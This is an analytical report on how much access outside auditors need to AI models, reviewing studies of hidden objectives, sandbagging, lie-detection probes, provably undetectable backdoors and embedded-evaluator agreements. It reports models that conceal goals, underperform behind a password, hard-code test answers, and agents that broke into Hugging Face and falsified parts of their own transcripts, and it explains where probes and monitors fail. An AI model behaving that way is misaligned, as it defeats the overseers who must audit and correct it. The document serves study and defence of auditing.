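In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to identify the objective and three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send queries.

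Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that asking the model directly never worked. Sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. These are separate networks that split a model's activations into many features, which people can often interpret by reading the texts that activate each one.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and the fourth team had neither, so it is impossible to tell from the results which one mattered. To separate the two, Anthropic would have needed another team with the training data but not the weights. The fourth team was also the only one limited to querying the model, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. No team had to examine a model with nothing wrong with it, so the game couldn't measure how often each method raises a false alarm.

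There is some evidence that access to training data can help auditors a great deal. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open models to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged this in about 70 per cent of test conversations. Otherwise they behaved normally. Lamerton and Roger then tried five query techniques, such as asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it. These detected nothing until the questions named the politician, and even then no technique worked more than 17 per cent of the time.

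Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. The ratings picked out planted conversations even when only one in 32 was planted, though less precisely than when they were common. At that rate, a random sample of 100 contains about three planted conversations on average, and contains none only 4 per cent of the time.

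The odds would be far worse with the training data of a commercial model. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 planted documents can create a backdoor, a behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, in a model of up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were scattered among 100 million documents, an auditor who read 100 at random would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing one. Lamerton and Roger didn't test any white-box methods, so examining the weights might have revealed the loyalty too.

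### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate three things an auditor might ask for by varying how far into the model the auditor can see (*ℓ*), how many queries the auditor can make (*n*) and how much computing power the auditor has (*p*).

In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network with *p* parameters that takes in whatever the auditor is allowed to see and produces a verdict. They trained it on examples where they knew the right answer and tested it on others. At the lowest level of access, the probe sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the numerical score behind the answer. Further levels add hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination of *ℓ*, *n* and *p* 64 times because the results depend partly on chance.

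**Measuring unfairness.** Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it favours one group of applicants. The fairness gap is

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps, and the probe estimated each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Greater access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

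This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers. If an auditor simply compares yes/no answers for *n* applicants, half from each group, the standard error can be as high as 1/√*n*, or 0.1 for 100 applicants. The uncertainty comes from which applicants the auditor sampled, and looking at hidden layers doesn't enlarge the sample.

**Detecting falsified answers.** In the second task, the bank cheats by returning the model's response to a different applicant from the one the auditor asked about. It chooses an applicant who is as similar as possible but received the opposite decision.

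Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

With only the yes/no decision, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Either decision is plausible for most applicants, so the decision alone doesn't reveal the swap. Averaged over all query and compute budgets, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe could also see the score behind the decision, and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and retains more information about which applicant the model actually processed. With full access, the average AUROC was therefore about 0.69, which means the probe would still rank about three pairs in ten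 incorrectly.

An auditor with a copy of the weights could do a much simpler test by running the applicant's data through the model and comparing the answers. An auditor who sees the activations only through the developer's interface can't do this without trusting the developer to run the right model on the right input.

**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to tell lies from honest replies. The average AUROC depended on access and data like this:

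| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore raised the probe's score slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But Gemma and Mistral differed enough that a rule about access based on one would be wrong for the other. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

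Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on unfamiliar lies, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user who has stated harmful intentions. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models under pressure gave a different answer from their usual one, the probes did no better than chance (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral). Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. This is probably because they had learned to recognise models instructed to lie, and not all the unfamiliar lies came from instructions.

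An auditor looking for a kind of lie with no collected examples should expect a result closer to 0.67 than to 0.98. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a better method might do more with the same access.

### When queries are enough

A probe with a few thousand parameters is a weak auditor by current standards. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) instead used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could write and run its own code. It examined small neural networks that predicted whether simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month. For one network, Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4 per cent of patients, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying relatives home.

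GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with only the network's predictions. It also found planted relationships in all 39 runs on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and described them just as accurately without the weights as with them. When Liu and Yang gave it the weights but no way to run code, it became unreliable on a network with 3,457 weights. The weights were essential only for repairing a network, which was the task it did worst.

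In a follow-up with real patients from a large stroke trial, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models. Using queries alone, GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60 per cent failed, mostly because they described real but tiny effects. About 15 per cent described something the program couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems for the healthy models than for the flawed ones, so a developer would need to check its reports before acting on them.

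Liu and Yang suggest that a vendor does not need to disclose its weights for an audit like this. That seems right for these networks, but the conditions strongly favoured queries. The models had at most 25 inputs, the planted flaws affected many patients, and GPT-6 Astra could make as many queries as it could compute in the time allowed. If a flaw affects 4 per cent of patients, a random sample of 100 has a less than 2 per cent chance of including none of them. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a secret rule triggered by one input combination in a trillion. Liu and Yang also mention a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which an auditor with few queries and no tools did worse than one that read the weights.

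### Language models with something to hide

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

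With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent and did not require access to the model's internals. It used a second AI to write many fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, where its training to keep quiet has less effect. White-box tools helped less. On one group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but on models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the investigator did 3 or 4 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone.

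The investigator's poor use of the tools was part of the problem. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The sparse autoencoder clearly helped with another model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising the success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. With two of the query tools, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

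Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had reached a similar result with models that kept a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender. White-box methods helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but starting the model's answer for it with words such as "My secret is:" helped more.

These results are evidence against the idea that white-box tools always beat queries. They don't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough, because a chat window doesn't let you write the model's half of the conversation or switch off the chat format. Cywiński and colleagues class some of these features as non-standard. The developer has to provide them, but can do so without revealing the weights.

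### The sandbagging game

A model that deliberately does badly on a test is "sandbagging". This matters because developers decide what safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by doing worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of those had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

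In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at activations, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90 per cent sure that all three healthy models were sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single worked answer to a test question and checked whether its scores rose, but they didn't have time to do this for all five. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, and the auditors correctly changed their minds about it. They also cleared one of the healthy models. But they became less suspicious of Oak, which they had judged correctly in the first phase, so they finished with two of the five models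 right.

A change from one to two is too small to mean much, especially as the auditors also had more time. The fine-tuning results are better evidence. Fine-tuning on a single worked answer recovered all of Cedar's hidden ability, which no prompt had done. Oak was sandbagging only on a set of hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on them. When the researchers did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The method also produced false alarms, because training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. One of them gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

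The auditors got less from the activations than they could have. In the first phase, a probe for deception correctly pointed to Cedar, but they didn't trust it enough to act on it. Their distrust was somewhat justified, because double negatives triggered the probes in a healthy model.

### Honest and dishonest denials

If two models use the same words to deny having a hidden goal, but only one has such a goal, nobody can tell from the text which is lying. This is the clearest case for examining models' internals, but detectors have struggled with it.

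Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 13 models that they had trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A judge that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

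Four months later Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better with larger probes and a collection of 163,016 transcripts. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and the probes had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. But a much simpler method did about as well. After the model's denial, they asked it whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for one of their most powerful probes. The simpler method requires only grey-box access, since the auditor needs only output probabilities.

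Even a probe with a very high AUROC can give an auditor many false alarms. On one model, the probe caught 94 per cent of lies and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, the probe would raise 94 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones in 100,000 replies.

Even with full access to the same model, an auditor could look in the wrong place. The model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught nearly all of its false denials when a business customer asked about hidden goals, but only 2 per cent when a free user asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free users. An auditor without a probe could have found the steering by posing as a business customer and asking where to rent computers.

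Probes have a smaller advantage when the text already contains the evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored AI agents that were secretly working on a second task, and their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Even a small difference in AUROC can mean a larger difference in how many bad steps are caught in practice. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, a probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than another AI reading the transcript.

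Parrack and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They gave the same monitor a transcript with and without a probe's scores and measured the improvement, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Goyal and colleagues describe the resulting advantage as weak.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Some faults can escape an auditor who has both the weights and the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

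The first applies to any model and concerns auditors who can only query it. A digital signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest developer could build such a check into a loan model, so that it approves any application with a valid signature hidden in the last few digits of its figures, and then sell approvals. To discover this through queries, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which is supposed to be practically impossible. An auditor with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

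The second result rules out that approach for certain learning algorithms that begin by generating random features. The developer can use the prescribed algorithm and training data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't tell the finished model from one trained without tampering.

The second proof covers only specific algorithms, not large language models, so it doesn't yet show that white-box audits of language models are pointless. It does mean that white-box access can't guarantee that an auditor will find every backdoor. Since the attack depends on the developer choosing the random numbers, an auditor could in principle prevent it by supplying them and watching the training, which would be an unusually demanding form of outside-the-box access.

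Some faults may be easier to remove than to find. In the sandbagging game, training on worked answers restored the hidden abilities more reliably than it revealed which models had been sandbagging. In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues published work on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

### Matching access to the question

An auditor who wants to measure how often a model does something, such as give a dangerous answer or an unfair refusal, should usually ask for more queries and a realistic set of inputs. Access to activations won't make up for testing the model on too few patient or applicant cases.

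Access to a model's internals is more useful when the auditor has reason to doubt the model's answers, because the developer may have swapped them or the model may be lying. Even then, output probabilities are sometimes enough. An auditor needs to fine-tune a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability, and a developer could offer fine-tuning as a service without handing over the weights. The training data is a good place to start looking for a planted behaviour, if the auditor can search it.

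These experiments are less useful for advising an auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to look for, because in most of them the auditors knew the sort of problem they were looking for. Liu and Yang's prompt even listed the three kinds of flaw they had planted. White-box tools might be more valuable in an open-ended search, because they can reveal clues that nobody thought to look for, or they might only produce more false leads.

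Tests on artificial models could make auditing look easier or harder than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training. But a team trying to beat the auditors built Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, so these may have been harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that many earlier test models believed the opposite of what they said, so a lie detector that flagged nothing may have been right.

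Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used as the investigator, is far from the strongest available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable models may make better use of the same tools. Their ranking of query tools above white-box tools could therefore change with a stronger investigator, even if access stayed the same.

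## What AI auditors are given now, and what more access would cost

In the auditing experiments, the researchers who trained the faulty models also decided what the auditors could see, and they had no business reason to withhold anything. Someone auditing a commercial model has to ask its developer for access.

Until recently, auditors could usually query a model for a few days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed, so they mostly find obvious flaws. OpenAI gave outside testers a little more access to GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, they could use early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved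 during training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to when auditors get access as well as how much they get. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and the danger at that stage depends partly on how well the company monitors them. An auditor with all the weights of the finished model might still not know whether the monitoring had gaps.

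### METR's report on four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got more access in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. They also gave it unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR used this access to write its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

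METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, under which METR had needed approval for the whole report.

But any company could leave before approving its material, and METR had agreed not to disclose that it had left, so readers can't tell whether four companies started or five. METR may have needed to make that offer to get anyone to take part, but a company with an alarming result would also have had the most reason to leave.

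The companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some supporting details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

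A reader responded to the online summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The criticism is fair, but the reader could make it only because METR had been so candid about the terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour while its own investigation continued. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

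The investigators had agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or how well the company was investigating it. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded a later intrusion into its own systems. Even with correct answers to all seven questions, the public would not know whether OpenAI's security had been adequate.

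The investigators had a very large quantity of records from the model mainly responsible, but they didn't have black-box access, so they couldn't query it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from slightly changing the agents' instructions to see whether the agents still misbehaved.

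OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Allowing for overlap, the team had about 1,300 in total.

To check whether anything was still missing, the investigators used a second record, a copy of a message board on which the agents had communicated. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The verifiers in Hawaii had also found gaps by comparing two records. Here, though, OpenAI supplied both records and could in theory have removed the same material from each, although METR noticed no sign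 that it had.

The original plan allowed only two days on site. The investigators at first thought one recurring word in the messages was the name of a project stage, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. A report written after the first visit might well have contained that mistake.

### How far to trust the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), so nobody could read them all. METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI supplied the usage free, and METR estimated its value at about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and METR expects that others remain.

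GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and 122 of the transcripts were its own. There is no evidence that its analysis favored itself or OpenAI, but a second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to send its confidential records to a competitor.

The agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, so the text did not always match what they had done. All the cases that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But the automated search that found 96 of them missed several others already known to the team, and METR could not rule out more successful tampering.

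Government verifiers have to worry about late, missing or mistaken documents from the developer. In an AI audit, the developer could hand over everything it has and still unknowingly mislead the auditor, if the system being audited has altered its own records. To guard against this, the auditor needs at least one record that the system can't write to.

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the public report. It allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". That is reassuring about the seven questions, but it doesn't apply to the ones METR agreed not to ask.

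METR also disclosed that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. Goyal and colleagues criticized the terms, citing the small team, the six days, the fixed questions, the missing model and OpenAI's power to redact as signs that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

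The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, because the team could compare two large records and OpenAI kept answering requests for more. It is weaker evidence of why the agents did it, because the team couldn't run experiments on the main model and the agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Their first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work on a developer's premises or within its systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed this but warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources,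 or if companies ignored their findings.

Anthropic gave METR such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the information to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic could still require redactions.

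METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 137 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three investigators at OpenAI. METR's team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

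They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Staff numbers and computing budgets aren't stored in a model's weights, so white-box access would not have provided them. That information came from outside-the-box access, which is also most of what NASA gives its verifiers.

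METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from a smaller METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto publication altogether. The review was based on a single internal document. METR's embedded team had far better access and lost far more of its evidence to redaction, which makes sense, because an auditor with more access sees more confidential material that may have to be removed.

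Deeper access can therefore make a finding both better informed and harder for others to check. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR about the hidden evidence. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR took no payment from the company, but other experts can't repeat the analysis.

METR did use its position to disagree with Anthropic in public, which an evaluator afraid of losing access could easily have avoided. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

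### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

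| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff on site for four months, with selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
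| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and old transcripts |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside a model during training | Use of its own software to analyse the model's internals |

Goodfire has the assignment that most clearly depends on white-box access, but it is reporting mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. It may do excellent work, but it is an awkward choice of independent auditor because its client reportedly wanted to buy it recently.

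NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that researchers were disappointed with the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees with complaints about the company.

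OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce wrote that its access in its own pilot "is not comparable" to an employee's.

Internal messages show what staff told each other before they knew an auditor would ask. The emails from Bracknell that Second Sight never received from the Post Office mattered for the same reason. Much of a company's internal messaging has nothing to do with safety, so the company could reasonably offer a search for agreed topics instead of the whole archive.

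One advantage of the rules on conversations is that a company has more reason to check an answer it must formally confirm. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that it may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule will keep some true and useful remarks out of the report, but it may also keep out errors like the one in the Toyota case, where NASA seems to have relied on a wrong statement about the memory.

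Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is harder to defend. It will have access to at least one such model, and the main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't.

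OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies this time, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that the company's own tests are poor, because nobody could use that in an attack.

### What the law requires

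The companies let these evaluators in voluntarily. The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating a right of access. Article 55 requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Auditors can't use this power unless the Commission appoints them.

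A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define this, though it treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. That is about four times as long as evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators. Apollo Research points out that adequate access for them includes the model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and raw output scores.

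California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition of these incidents is narrow and centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under this law, because the agents involved were officially taking a test, even though they broke into a real company. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law gives independent auditors a right to examine a model.

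A US executive order of June 2026 called for a nominally voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The companies' pledge to work with outside auditors is in a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed.

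In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Deutscher (2026) covered the proposals the same day in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Anthropic already has evaluators on site, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that has none.

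### Trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about deeper access, and even fairly modest access can reveal more than it seems to. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out part of a model's design from its output probabilities.

The mathematics is simple. Just before a language model chooses a word, it has reduced its calculations to a list of *d* numbers, which we can call **h**. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, **W**, to get a score for every word in its vocabulary:

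**s** = **Wh**

If the vocabulary has 100,000 words, **s** contains 100,000 scores, all computed from the same *d* numbers. Someone who collects these lists of scores for many different questions will find that, after the first *d* lists, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. They can therefore work out *d*, the width of the model, which a company may prefer to keep secret.

An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally pass on what they learn. They might see one company solve a training problem and later ask a rival why it doesn't do the same. A confidentiality agreement forbids this, but the evaluator will still remember what they saw. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which at least give the knowledge time to become outdated.

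Access by ordinary customers already carries some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used a model's public interface to infer its characteristics, extract training data or train a copycat. The risk of giving a vetted auditor more access should therefore be judged by what the auditor could learn beyond what any paying customer already can. The objection is weak against sharing output probabilities under a confidentiality agreement and much stronger against sharing the full recipe for training a model.

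### Theft and misuse

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without paying and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Auditors can avoid most of this danger by working on the company's premises, or through de facto white-box access, which lets them run tests without copying the weights.

The company can also limit how much data leaves. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the auditor could receive at most 1 gigabyte a day (both invented figures), copying them directly would take more than five years. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can still help someone reconstruct parts of a model, so the company also has to watch what the auditor asks for.

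Auditors can have security problems of their own. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. OpenAI described a case in which the outside testing firm Irregular had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

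These cases support careful controls more than they support keeping auditors out. The key stolen from METR gave access only to models the public could already use. The far more serious break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test.

Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an auditor opens, background checks, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. These would suit an auditor reading safety reports but would hinder one who needs to run software.

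### Privacy and cost

Auditors need real conversations to test a model on questions that it can't easily distinguish from ordinary use. The users who wrote them probably did not expect a stranger to read them. A company could remove names, but people often reveal who they are in other ways, particularly when they ask about their health.

One answer is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer in which the auditor's program can analyse data without the auditor seeing it. For example, the program could count how often the medicine model gave children the wrong dose and release only the total. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. A company could use one to prove that an answer came from the model it claimed to run. This would expose the bank that swapped one applicant's result for another's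 in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, without requiring the bank to hand over its weights.

Charnock and colleagues don't think these tools are ready for wide use. The tools need to be more efficient for very large calculations, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. For now, privacy depends mostly on confidentiality agreements and on showing auditors only the personal data they need.

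Giving auditors more access mainly takes staff time and causes delays. Someone has to set up accounts, review requests and answer questions, and the people who know how to do this securely may already be busy. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers who were also trying to deal with the incident. A 20-day evaluation can also delay a release, or the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use.

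Standard terms would help, because the two sides now negotiate almost everything from scratch. Charnock and colleagues also suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the work. That employee would need enough time for it, which NASA's contractors don't always give their liaisons.

Companies often volunteer for outside assessments, and Charnock and colleagues argue from this that the benefits of more access may outweigh the drawbacks. But volunteering only shows that companies find the current amount of access worthwhile, and the drawbacks of giving more could be much greater for them.

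### Grading access

Not every model justifies these costs. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels and match them to the terms that the European Code uses to define "appropriate" access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
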